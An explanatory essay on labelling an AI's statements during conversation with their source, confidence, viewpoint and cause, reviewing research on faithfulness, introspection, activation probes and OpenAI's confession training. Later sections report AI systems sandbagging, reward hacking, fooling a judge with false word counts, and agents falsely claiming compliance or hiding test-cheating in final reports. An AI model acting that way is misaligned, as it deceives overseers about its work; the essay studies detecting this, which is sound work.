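# Live annotation of an AI's reasoning and perspective in conversation: what it can show and how to check it

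## What a live annotation is

A live annotation is a label that appears beside an AI system's words during the conversation. Each label is one claim about one statement: where the statement came from, how sure the system is of it, whose viewpoint it expresses, or what led the system to it. People in the conversation can act on the label right away, for instance by asking for a source or giving the statement less weight.

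Take an invented case. A city is considering a congestion charge, a fee for driving into the centre, and holds a public panel about it. An AI assistant sits on the panel. A shop owner has said that she opposes the charge. The moderator then asks the assistant to argue for it, and the assistant replies that the charge would cut traffic in the centre and that a discount for local traders would keep the cost to shops low. Four labels appear beside the reply:

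- source: memory, not looked up
- confidence: 80%
- speaking as: advocate, at the moderator's request
- main reason: traffic figures

A careful human panellist might volunteer much the same information, and most listeners would probably accept it without checking. Whether they should depends on how the labels were produced.

No established system or research field seems to be called "live annotation". The evidence on whether such labels can be right comes from research on other questions: whether a model's written reasoning matches what drove its answer, whether models can report their own states, how well stated confidence tracks accuracy, what researchers can read from a network's internals, and how people respond to explanations on a screen.

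Some recent chat interfaces come close to this idea. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes one that displays a notice naming the type of manipulative pressure in a chatbot's latest reply. When the user opens that reply, the interface highlights the relevant wording and names the tactic and a possible hidden incentive behind it. The user can judge whether the highlighted words match the named tactic. The incentive is harder to check, because the wording of a reply doesn't show why the system produced it. The annotation "Main reason: traffic figures" is hard to check for the same reason.

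### How a language model produces an answer

The assistant on the panel runs on a language model, which is software trained on a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how the model processes them. The model turns each token of the conversation so far into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a component called attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a second component transforms the result. Both add their output to the running list for that position. The numbers the model computes along the way are called its activations.

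At the end of the stack the model converts the activations at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this last step as a formula, which in simplified notation is:

p(next token) = softmax(W · LN(h))

Here h is the final list of activations, LN is a rescaling step, and W is a table of learned numbers with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose "traffic", "pollution" and "noise" were the only candidates after "the charge would cut", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the procedure on the longer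 text. *The Illusion of Friendship* (2026) points out that an end marker is one of the candidate tokens, and the reply stops when the software picks it.

In the panel example, attention runs over everything earlier in the conversation, so the shop owner's objection and the moderator's request are available to the model at every token of the reply. So is whatever the model learned about traffic in training. The layers add these influences into the same lists of numbers, and the ordinary procedure doesn't record how much each one counted. A researcher can try to work that out afterwards.

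Many current systems also write out some working before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls them reasoning systems and their working a chain of thought. It compares models with and without a chain of thought on a riddle about something that is dark, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. The model without one answers "sugar cube" and defends the answer line by line. The reasoning model writes out several candidates, including a pencil and a candle, and comes to favour coffee beans.

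A chain of thought consists of tokens that the model generates in the same way as its answer. Each token joins the input, so the model can build on interim results it has already written down, but the text doesn't contain all of the computation. In *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of how models carry out multi-step reasoning, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the reasoning inside the activations from the reasoning that a model writes out. They describe the written version as a "lossy projection" of the internal states, because a network often follows several routes to an answer in parallel and one written account can capture at most one of them. In one experiment they review, models still solved complex problems when rows of dots replaced the written steps, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from the extra computation and not from the words. Pan and colleagues also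 caution that much of the research on mechanisms relies on toy models and synthetic data, so it's unclear how far these findings apply to a current commercial assistant.

An AI-made label about how an answer came about is either more generated text or a measurement of the model's activations. Generated text comes from the same token-by-token procedure as the answer and can be just as fluent when it's wrong. A listener can't interpret a measurement, such as a reading of 3.1, until someone has shown what the scale tracks.

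The label "Confidence: 80%" is easily confused with two other quantities. If the model wrote the label, "80" is text it generated, just like the word "traffic". The probability the model assigned to writing "80" at that point is a different number. The chance that the charge would actually cut traffic is a third. The three might agree in a well-trained system, but someone has to check.

### Where labels come from

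The easiest source for a label is the model that made the statement. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs a model to follow every sentence with a confidence score between 0.00 and 1.00, where scores up to 0.20 mean speculation and scores from 0.95 mean near-certainty. The prompt also describes the model as having "perfect privileged access" to its internal confidence, but that description doesn't make it true, and the model can follow the format while giving scores that don't track anything. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark of how well assistants remember users' preferences, has a related setting in which the model lists its claims and the display software prints a confidence note after each one.

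A self-written label can still be more than a guess. While writing it, the model can attend to activations at earlier positions, including those that produced the reply, so its earlier state can inform the label. Whether a given model uses those activations this way is an empirical question that reading the label can't settle.

A second model can write the label instead, using only the first model's text. This avoids relying on a model's account of itself. But if the shop owner's objection changed the reply in a way the wording doesn't show, the second model can't detect that influence.

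The instructions to the second model also matter. *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (2026) gives a prompt for turning part of a chain of thought into a spoken line of at most ten words. The line may draw only on the reasoning up to that point, which is a sensible safeguard, but it also must not contradict the final response. Suppose the assistant first leaned against the charge in its chain of thought and later accepted it. An accurate line about the early reasoning would contradict the final response, so the prompt would forbid it.

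Developers can end up with second-model labels unintentionally. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, the reasoning text that developers receive is a summary written by a different model. No setting returns the raw chain of thought, and many of the models return no reasoning text unless the developer asks for it. A developer who builds "main reason: traffic figures" out of this text is labelling a summary of a chain of thought, which was itself only a partial account of the computation. The shop owner could be left out at any of these steps. Anthropic states that the summaries preserve the key ideas, but outside developers cannot compare them with the original.

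The third source is the activations. The nearest thing to a working system of live annotation may be the chat interface that Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, built at the MIT Media Lab. It shows scores for six traits, among them empathy and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), and updates them at every turn. For each trait the researchers averaged the model's activations over responses that showed the trait, did the same for responses that showed its opposite, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction, v. The score is then

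s = (a · v) / ‖v‖²

where a stands for the activations at the end of the user's message, just before the reply begins. In words, the score is how far the model's current state points along the trait's direction. Karny and colleagues chose this over a second model reading the text because a model may have given way to a user's bias without the wording showing it, which is exactly the worry about the shop owner.

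The number still needs interpreting. To validate the scores, the researchers wrote instructions that asked the model for each trait at levels from 1 to 10, and the scores followed the requested level closely (R² of at least 0.90 for all six traits). This is good evidence that the scores track how strongly an instruction calls for a trait, but weaker evidence about what they show in a live argument between several people. If the sycophancy score rose beside the congestion-charge reply, the model might have been deferring to the shop owner, or to the moderator, who had just asked it to argue one side. The method also requires access to the activations, so the team ran a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on its own machines. People who reach a commercial model only through the company's servers usually don't have that access. Some help of this kind does seem worth having. In an earlier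 study, *Neural Transparency* (Karny, 2025), people designing their own chatbots misjudged eleven of the fifteen traits that the study could analyse.

Some labels need neither the model's word nor a measurement, because the software around the model keeps records. OpenAI's documentation for its web search tool describes one such record. When a model uses the tool, the response includes a separate entry for the call, which shows whether the model searched, opened a page or looked for something within a page. The developer can also request the full list of addresses that the model consulted. (The documentation uses the word "annotations" for the links that a reply cites, a narrower sense than the one here.)

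If the panel assistant can only get outside material through a tool like this and the log is empty, then "not looked up" is true, and nobody has to ask the model. The label "memory" could still be wrong, because the traffic figures might have come from a briefing document that the organisers put in the prompt, or from another panellist ten minutes earlier. Whoever builds the label therefore has to check the transcript too. If the log does contain searches, it proves that pages reached the model, but not that the answer relies on them. Similarly, the transcript establishes that the moderator asked for an advocate, but not whether the assistant stuck to that role. Even so, where a record exists, a builder should use it in preference to anything a model writes.

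### Faithful and plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the process behind the model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Most later work on explanations relies on this distinction. An explanation can have either property without the other, and they argue that a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case. In their example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's real reasoning.

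Suppose the assistant included the discount for local traders because of what the shop owner said. Had she kept quiet, it would have argued for the full charge. The source label is still true, and the search log confirms it. The 80% may be a fair figure for the claim about traffic, but a listener could easily think it also covers the discount. "Speaking as: advocate" correctly describes the role the moderator requested, but the advocate has conceded something to an opponent. Nobody on the panel would find this odd, because human advocates often make concessions. "Main reason: traffic figures" explains only the first half of the reply. All four labels sound right, but a listener who relied on them would not learn that the shop owner had changed the assistant's case.

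This is a possibility, not a finding about panels. In related work, Pan and colleagues report that models often go along with a user's mistaken premise and give plausible reasons for doing so, even when they have the correct information. The shop owner might influence the answer less, because she voiced an opinion rather than a factual mistake and wasn't the one giving the assistant its instructions.

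Rerunning the conversation several times without the shop owner's remark could help, by showing whether the discount goes away. Reading the labels more carefully wouldn't help. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by inspecting it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do that wouldn't need the explanation.

They also warn against the subtler mistake of inferring that explanations are faithful because people do better with them than without them. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model decided. The same caution applies to live annotation. In a randomised study with 246 participants,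 Karny and colleagues found that their interface improved people's ability to anticipate and evaluate the chatbot's behaviour. This suggests that the display is useful, but the evidence that it is faithful has to come from the separate validation of the scores.

Perfect faithfulness is probably too much to expect. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will always find some input on which it is wrong. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model, task and kind of input. A system's source labels might be dependable while its main-reason labels are not, or its main-reason labels might be accurate on arithmetic but not on contested local politics. Measuring how faithful a method is remains difficult. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation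 problem because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly. They use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary between tasks and models. The panel's organisers would therefore have to test the labels again if they switched models.

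## Deciding what each label should claim

Anyone who builds labels has to decide what would make a label wrong before producing any. The four labels beside the panel assistant's reply look alike on the screen, but checking them takes very different kinds of evidence. Most of "source: memory, not looked up" can be checked against the log and the transcript, but whether "main reason: traffic figures" is correct depends on what the assistant would have said in a conversation that never took place.

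The table covers those four kinds of label and two more a builder might want: the type of reasoning step, and whether the assistant has withheld something.

| Label | What would make it true | What could show it false | How hard that evidence is to get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source ("memory, not looked up") | The content did not reach the model through a tool, a document or another speaker | A search in the log, or the same figure earlier in the transcript | Easy, if the software keeps full records |
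| Confidence ("80%") | About 80% of the statements with this label turn out to be true | A large batch of such statements in which the share is clearly different | Easy for questions with known answers, slow or impossible for forecasts and disputed questions |
| Reasoning step ("comparison") | The passage fits the definition of that step | Readers who apply the same definitions and choose another label | Moderate, because it takes several readers and they often disagree |
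| Cause ("main reason: traffic figures") | Without the figures, the assistant would probably not have made the statement | Reruns without the figures in which the assistant still makes it | Moderate if the figures are in the prompt, very hard if they come from training |
| Perspective ("advocate, at the moderator's request") | The moderator assigned the role and the statement keeps to it | No such request in the transcript, or a statement that departs from the role | Easy for the request, a matter of judgement for the rest |
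| Withheld ("nothing relevant left out") | The model had no relevant information that it kept out of the reply | A relevant item in the prompt or chain of thought that is missing from the reply | One omission refutes it, but no search can confirm it |

The source label would be better without the word "memory", which implies that the figures came from training. Hardly anyone outside the company that trained the model could check that. "No search, and not in the transcript" is clumsier, but it can be checked against the records.

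No single outcome can refute "confidence: 80%". If the city introduces the charge and traffic stays the same, the statement may be one of the 20% expected to be wrong. Testing the label requires a batch of statements. Out of 50 independent statements labelled 80%, about 40 should be true, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 2.8. If only 30 are true, the labels are almost certainly too high. Nobody can score the statement until someone defines "cut traffic", including by how much, by when and compared with what. If the builder means the 80% as a report of the model's internal state, it needs different tests.

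Listeners may take the perspective label "speaking as: advocate" to mean that the assistant would say something else without the role. That is a claim about cause, which the transcript can't confirm. To check it, the builder would have to ask the assistant the same question without the role.

Labels about withholding are probably the hardest to get right. Every reply leaves out nearly everything the model could have said, so the label needs some standard of relevance. Suppose the organisers' briefing mentions that shop takings fell for a year in a city with a similar charge, and the assistant, as an advocate, leaves this out. Anyone with the briefing can spot the omission, but whether the assistant left the fact out *because* it would hurt the case is again a question about causes. And if the model learned the fact in training, there is no document to compare the reply with. A builder can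 create test cases by planting a fact in the prompt, instructing the model to keep it confidential, and checking whether the label indicates that something is missing. For live use, a narrower label such as "omits the briefing's figures on shop takings" seems safer, since a second model could produce it by comparing two texts.

### Labels for reasoning steps

Researchers have already published label sets for the steps in a chain of thought, and a builder could borrow one. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MR-ALIGN*, use 15 labels in four groups:

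- managing the reasoning: framing, backtracking, self-verification, evaluation
- problem-solving: decomposition, chaining
- working with knowledge: causal reasoning, retrieval, analogy, synthesis, comparison, categorisation, case analysis
- communication: explanation, summarisation

They wanted to train models to answer factual questions better by giving more weight to the transitions between steps that distinguish helpful from harmful reasoning. To get the labels, they first had GPT-5, an OpenAI model, describe the steps in 2,000 examples in its own words. This gave well over 2,000 different descriptions, which they clustered into the final 15. Two other models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Chat, then independently gave each step one or two labels, with a confidence score for each label. Any label that both models chose was kept. When the two models differed, a fixed rule could add other labels with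 high scores, and GPT-5 decided the cases the rule left open.

Wang and colleagues also had two doctoral students label 775 steps by hand. Working from the same definitions, the students chose identical labels for 51% of the steps. Agreement rises to 83% if a match only requires one student's labels to include all of the other's, so that "retrieval" matches "retrieval and evaluation". The looser measure suits the paper's purpose of estimating how often one kind of step follows another, but the stricter figure seems more relevant for someone on the panel who sees a single label. The students took roughly 9 and 12 hours, or between 40 seconds and a minute per step, so human labellers would struggle to keep up with a live conversation.

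In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) use only six labels: initialising (restating the task), deduction, adding knowledge, example testing, uncertainty estimation and backtracking. They developed these by examining 100 chains of thought from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and 100 answers from GPT-4o. GPT-4o then assigned the labels, using a prompt that defined each in one line.

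The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4o sometimes missed a behaviour or reported one that wasn't there, and some of their published examples look doubtful. In a chain of thought about drawing hearts from a pack of cards, "Hmm, let's see" is labelled as uncertainty estimation, and "Let me calculate that" is labelled as initialising, although the model is already halfway through the problem. A panel member who saw "the assistant is unsure" beside a filler phrase would be misled.

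Both sets of labels are also unclear about where knowledge comes from. Wang and colleagues define retrieval as acquiring external evidence, and it is the most common label in their training data, at about a quarter of the total. They describe no search tool for the model that wrote those chains of thought, so "retrieval" there presumably means that the model recalled something, or wrote as if it had. Venhoff and colleagues describe adding knowledge as bringing in "external knowledge" in their main text, but as "recalled facts" in the prompt for GPT-4o. This ambiguity hardly matters for their research, but on the panel, most listeners would take "retrieval" to mean that the assistant had looked something up, which would contradict the source label.

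Even a correct step label describes the form of the text, not its cause. A reader could rightly label the sentence about traffic "causal reasoning", because it claims that the charge affects traffic, but the label doesn't explain what caused the assistant to write the sentence. The sentence about the discount might count as "synthesis", and it would still count if the shop owner had never spoken.

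Nor does a sensible series of steps have to lead to the answer that people see. When Wang and colleagues gave a set of science questions to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the correct answer appeared in the chain of thought or in the final answer, but not in both, for 14% of the questions. (They matched exact wording, which may inflate the figure.)

Venhoff and colleagues do have some causal evidence. For four of their labels, they computed a direction in the model's activations, much as Karny and colleagues did for traits such as sycophancy, and added or subtracted it while the model was reasoning. On 50 new tasks, adding the backtracking direction made the models backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less. So the backtracking label seems to correspond to something inside these models. But the experiment doesn't show why a model backtracked at a particular point, or whether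 this changed its answer.

### What people can report about their own thinking

Psychologists have long argued about whether people can name the causes of their own behaviour. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, concluded that they often can't. In one of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent, among other things. The pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20% on average. When the researchers asked for reasons, the students almost never mentioned the pairs, although nearly all of them could still recall most of them. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

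In another study, 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the interviewer suggested it.

People can also name a cause that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib. The two versions had practically the same emotional impact, with average ratings less than 0.1 apart on a seven-point scale. But 86% of the students who had read the passage said it had increased the impact. This is the closest human parallel to "main reason: traffic figures", because the researchers could test the stated reason by removing the passage.

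Nisbett and Wilson think that people answer such questions by judging what cause would be plausible, rather than by remembering the process. If so, an outsider should do about as well. In an experiment they describe, participants read a job applicant's file and rated her on four qualities. They then said how five details, such as her looks or a spilled cup of coffee, had affected each rating. Observers who hadn't seen the file guessed what the effects would be. For intelligence, the participants' reports correlated with the real effects at 0.94, and the observers' guesses at 0.98. For likeability, sympathy and flexibility, the participants' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the observers did about as badly. These numbers are rough because each correlation is based on only five details.

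Their conclusion about evidence is useful even to someone who doubts the rest. To show that people have access to their own mental processes, their reports have to be more accurate than the guesses of an observer who knows only the general situation. The same standard would work for a self-written label about a cause. If a second model can name the assistant's reasons equally well from a short description of the panel, the assistant's own account adds nothing, even when it's right.

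The evidence has weaknesses. Nisbett and Wilson deliberately chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they say their own predictions about what would matter were no better than their participants' reports. They also accept that some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish, and that their studies don't prove that people could never report such causes accurately. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) is harsher, calling their review of earlier research selective and arguing that the results don't hold up after accounting for participants' responses to what they think the experimenter wants. Other critics objected to the statistics, and a reanalysis of the job-applicant experiment found clear signs that participants had some access to their cognitive processes. The evidence still supports the weaker claim that a sincere and sensible reason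 can be wrong, which is enough to rule out accepting a cause label on trust.

Ericsson and Simon (1980) argue in *Verbal Reports as Data* that people can report what they are currently attending to, because it is in short-term memory. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 aloud can say "315" when they reach that intermediate result. Putting a mental image into words takes an extra step, but the person is still describing something they have in mind. But people asked for their motives or reasons may never have attended to them, and then they have to infer an answer. Ericsson and Simon think this is why Nisbett and Wilson's participants did so badly.

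It is easy to mistake a report of what came to mind for an explanation of how it came to mind. Nisbett and Wilson mention an acquaintance who claimed to know exactly how he had remembered his mother's maiden name. He said he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. That may well be an accurate report of what came to mind, but it doesn't explain how he remembered his uncle's surname. A chain of thought can likewise seem to explain more than it does.

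Ericsson and Simon also note that if a researcher asks "Did you use X as a subgoal?", a "yes" is weak evidence because the question supplied the answer. The evidence is stronger if the person brings up X while thinking aloud. For the same reason, a builder shouldn't put much weight on a "yes" when the assistant has to say whether the shop owner influenced it. If the assistant doesn't mention her, that is also weak evidence that she had no influence. Ericsson and Simon quote an older remark by the psychologist Karl Duncker that a record of someone's thinking is relatively reliable for what it contains but not for what it leaves out.

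### How far this applies to language models

Reports of content need different evidence from claims about causes, whether a person or a model makes them. "The briefing gives a figure for traffic" reports content, and anyone can compare it with the briefing. "I relied on that figure" is a claim about a cause.

The psychological findings themselves apply less well to models. Ericsson and Simon's case for thinking aloud depends on a theory of human short-term memory. A chain of thought isn't such a memory, so we can't assume it is reliable just because thinking aloud often is. Nisbett and Wilson's results give some grounds for suspicion. A model has learned from many ordinary human explanations, so it may be able to produce a plausible reason without any access to its own processing. This is a reason to test models, but it isn't evidence that they fail.

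Models are easier to study than people in one respect, because a builder can rerun the same conversation with one thing changed. A student who has read the passage about the crib can't unread it, so the researchers had to compare different groups of students.

### Turning a reason into a prediction

The label "Main reason: traffic figures" is too vague to be proven wrong because it doesn't specify which statement it explains, which figures are involved, or which other reasons they supposedly outweigh.

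The label can only sensibly apply to the claim that the charge would cut traffic, not to the discount. As for the figures, if the assistant recalled them from training, nobody can take them out of the conversation, and it's very hard to find out what it would have said without them. So suppose that the source label was wrong, and that the figures came from the organisers' briefing, which reports a 15% fall in traffic in a similar city. The label can then become:

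*Without the 15% figure in the briefing, I would not have said that the charge would cut traffic.*

A model's replies vary from one run to the next, so "would not have said" has to mean "would have been much less likely to say". The size of the effect is

effect = P(claim | figure present) − P(claim | figure absent)

where P is the share of reruns in which the assistant makes the claim about traffic. The builder should decide in advance how large the effect has to be, say at least 0.5. Now imagine that the assistant makes the claim in 20 out of 20 reruns with the figure and in 18 out of 20 without it. The estimated effect is 0.1, and the label is wrong. This wouldn't be very surprising. The moderator asked for an argument in favour of a congestion charge, and less traffic is the obvious one.

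Calling a cause "main" requires comparing it with other possible causes. If the assistant makes the claim in only 6 of 20 reruns without the moderator's request, the effect of the request is 0.7. That makes it the stronger of the two causes, though there could always be a stronger one that nobody thought to test.

Even if the prediction fails, the figure may have played a part. The briefing and the model's general knowledge might each be enough to produce the claim, so removing only one would change nothing. Nisbett and Wilson face a related problem, because some of the influences they studied may have been necessary but not sufficient, and participants who named something else as more important may have been right. It is therefore better to avoid the word "reason" on labels. "Would not have said this without the 15% figure" is longer, but it claims only what the reruns can check.

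The new wording lets other people catch a mistaken label, but it doesn't make the label any easier for the assistant to get right. The students who judged the passage about the crib made much the same kind of claim, and most of them got it wrong. Ericsson and Simon classify such questions about hypothetical conditions as requiring inference rather than recall.

They can also test for the shop owner's influence, since "Without the shop owner's objection, I would have argued for the full charge" is a prediction of the same form. If the discount appears in 17 of 20 reruns with her objection and in 3 of 20 without it, the panel should see that label too.

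## Producing labels in words

After deciding what a label should claim, a builder has to choose how to produce it. The assistant can be prompted or trained to tag its own statements. The interface can display the assistant's chain of thought. The assistant can write a report after it has answered, or a second model can read the assistant's text and write the label. The biggest practical difference between these methods is timing. A label written before the answer becomes part of the assistant's input and can change the answer.

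### Tags inside the reply

The easiest method is to instruct the panel assistant in its prompt to end each sentence with a tag such as "source: briefing; confidence: 80%". The display software then removes the tags and prints them beside the sentences. This needs no training and works with almost any model. The model will sometimes skip a tag or change the format, so the software needs a rule for untagged sentences. Showing no tag is safer than repeating the previous one.

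Some commercial models may refuse to tag their sentences with reasons. Anthropic warns developers that several recent Claude models, including Claude Opus 5.5, might refuse a request to write out their internal reasoning in their replies. These models would probably accept "tag each sentence with its source", but they might refuse "tag each sentence with the reasoning that led to it".

Developers can also train a model to produce tags. *Self-RAG* (Asai and colleagues, 2023), an early example, added "reflection tokens" to the vocabulary of a model that answers questions using retrieved documents. One kind of token indicates whether the model should look something up before continuing. Others indicate whether a retrieved passage is relevant, whether it supports the new sentence fully, partly or not at all, and how useful the answer is. A critic model learned to imitate example judgements from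 GPT-4, then inserted the tokens into the main model's training text.

Each tag is one token from a short list, so the software can read the model's probability for every option. It might find 60% for "fully supported", 30% for "partly" and 10% for "not at all", which is more informative than a single written verdict, though these probabilities still need testing. The support token indicates only whether the passage supports the sentence, not whether the passage caused the model to write it, so anyone can check the token by reading both.

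### Before, within or after

If the panel assistant writes "main reason: traffic figures" before its reply, the reply will probably concentrate on traffic, and the label may come true because the assistant wrote it. That can be an advantage with a label like "speaking as: advocate", which makes the reply more likely to stay in the role. It's riskier for confidence labels, because an assistant that writes "80%" before stating a claim may then word the claim to suit the number. An early label also can't cover anything that only comes up during the reply, such as the discount for local traders, and the panel has to wait for the label before it can read the reply.

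Even a label at the top of a response may be a rationalisation, because the model may have settled on its answer before writing the label. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites evidence that models can commit to an answer before they generate any reasoning text.

A label placed between two sentences of a reply can affect the second one. If the assistant writes "confidence: 40%" after its claim about traffic, the next sentence may be more cautious than it would have been without the label. Labeling also competes with writing the reply, because the model has to produce accurate labels and a good argument in the same stream of text. If training rewards replies that people like, it also rewards the model for writing labels that please them.

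Some evidence suggests that replies leave out things a label ought to mention. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* looked at cases where a misleading hint had influenced a model's answer. In 55.4% of those where the chain of thought acknowledged the hint, the visible answer didn't. For two of the models, the figure was over 90%. The study didn't test tags, but a builder who relies on the reply to disclose influences should expect many omissions.

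A label written after the reply can't change it, and can cover all of it, including the discount. But the model now has a finished answer to explain, and it may choose a plausible reason, as Nisbett and Wilson's participants seem to have done. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that models tend not to acknowledge when a chain of thought has influenced their answer. The label may also arrive too late. At 50 tokens per second, a 200-token report takes four seconds, and by then another panellist may be talking.

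A label written after one reply can influence the next if the software leaves it in the conversation history. For example, "speaking as: advocate" may keep the assistant arguing for the charge after the moderator has moved on. The software can prevent this by removing old labels from the model's input. It can also show a label above a reply that the model wrote first, by holding the reply back until the label is ready.

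Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of the same label written before and after an answer. A builder can run one fairly easily by asking the congestion question 20 times with the label first, 20 times with it last and 20 times without it. If the discount appears in 15 of the replies without a label but only 6 with the label first, the label is changing what the assistant argues.

### Confessions

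The most developed method for reports after the answer is OpenAI's confessions, described in *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025). After the model has answered, it receives a system message with instructions to report on that answer. In the report, the model lists the instructions and goals that the answer should have met, including implicit ones, and analyses whether the answer met each of them. It also lists any uncertainties and difficult judgement calls.

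The company trains the model to write these confessions by reinforcement learning, which gives each output a score, called a reward, and makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The answer receives its usual reward for correctness, style, safety and so on. A separate reward model scores only the confession, on whether it lists all the objectives, analyzes them accurately and covers the uncertainties. Neither reward affects the other, so a model that cheated can keep the reward for its answer and earn another for reporting the cheating.

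The second reward model could be fooled too, but Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that training can still favour honesty. In their example, an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance of fooling them, so training favours the trick. In the confession, denying the trick might also succeed half the time. But the model can easily show how the trick works, and if the reward model accepts this admission more than half the time, admitting it is the better strategy. The argument depends on admissions being easy to verify, which seems reasonable for a trick in code but less so for a claim like "the shop owner's objection changed my proposal".

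OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks unlike its training data. The tests were designed to provoke the model into scheming, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), breaking instructions and making up facts. On average, the probability that the model both broke an instruction and failed to confess was 4.4%.

OpenAI defines the 95.6% figure as a share of all answers, including those that broke no instruction, not as the share of violations that the model confessed to. If the model had broken an instruction in half of its answers, it would have failed to confess to about 9% of the violations. If it had broken one in a tenth of its answers, it would have failed to confess to 44%. A panel member who sees the label "all instructions followed" needs to know how often that label is false. Assuming no false confessions, it would be false about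 8% of the time in the first case and 5% in the second.

One published example shows why it helps to separate the report from the answer. A user asked for a letter from a chef, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model noted in its chain of thought that exact counts would be hard to ensure. It then wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence of the letter, although the counts were wrong. These false labels inside the answer helped fool a judge that was bad at counting. In its confession, the model marked this objective as "did not comply".

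OpenAI also used tasks of this kind to train a model against a weak judge, which scored both the answers and the confessions. As training went on, the answers fooled the judge more often, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly 100% of its failures to comply. This is good evidence that a report can stay honest while the answer gets worse, although a wrong word count is unusually easy to check.

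Barak and colleagues later compared reports from before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. A judge model checked for the bad behaviour that each test was meant to provoke. Training made little difference when the behaviour hadn't occurred, since the untrained model usually got this right already. When it had occurred, the trained model was more likely to report it and to mark an objective as failed, and less likely to report uncertainty. That could reflect more honesty or just more thorough reports. According to OpenAI, nearly all of the remaining misses happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't detected a mistake.

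The results got worse on a test for sandbagging (doing badly on purpose). The test tells the model that its developers won't deploy it if it scores above 50%. Most of the apparent misses were borderline cases in which the model reported submitting wrong answers, but not that it did so to stay below the threshold. This seems an important weakness for live annotation, because the report describes the action correctly but leaves out the cause.

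The researchers also tested whether confessions help a monitor, a second model that checks the first model's behaviour for a particular property. In several of the tests, the monitor had to detect whether a hint or bias had influenced the answer. It often did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought, although confessions helped in some cases. The shop owner's influence is much closer to these tests than to the one on word counts, so I don't expect a confession to reveal it reliably.

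Confessions have two advantages over chains of thought. Like other self-written labels, they can draw on activations that never became text, and they still work when the model answers without a chain of thought. Barak and colleagues don't yet know how much the reports improve with access to those activations. They also note that a model might answer the report's questions honestly but leave out problems nobody thought to ask about.

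*Split Personality Training* (2026) raises the further concern that confession training could in theory make ordinary answers worse, because it changes the same weights (the model's learned numbers) that produce them. The paper instead proposes putting an honest reviewer in an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The software switches the adapter off while the model writes its answer, so training the reviewer can't affect the answer.

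Ordinary end-of-task reports can be much less honest. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) sorted the final reports that AI agents wrote after breaking a rule during realistic work tasks. In 49 of the 119 reports from the six models with the most violations, the agent falsely claimed that it had complied. In another 44, it described the action without calling it a violation, and it disclosed the violation in only 24. The other six models disclosed their violations in most runs, though the samples were small for at least two of them.

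*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports 467 programming episodes in which agents cheated where the tests conflicted with the specification. The agents recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 97% of these episodes, but only 259 of the final reports (55%) disclosed it even partly. Two other models made these judgements and agreed well with each other. Confusion can't explain most of the missing disclosures, because the agents had already written about the conflict in their reasoning.

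Models can also confess to things that aren't true. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested three models on four traits that nobody had trained them to have, such as inventing citations. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct falsely confessed on 7 or 8 of the 40 questions about each trait, compared with at most 1 in 40 for two Qwen models. A builder should measure both false and missed admissions separately for each model.

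### Reasoning text in current products

The main commercial providers don't give developers the original chain of thought, so developers using their models can't simply display it instead of asking for a report, even though the text already exists by the time the answer appears. The chain of thought also may not mention what drove the answer.

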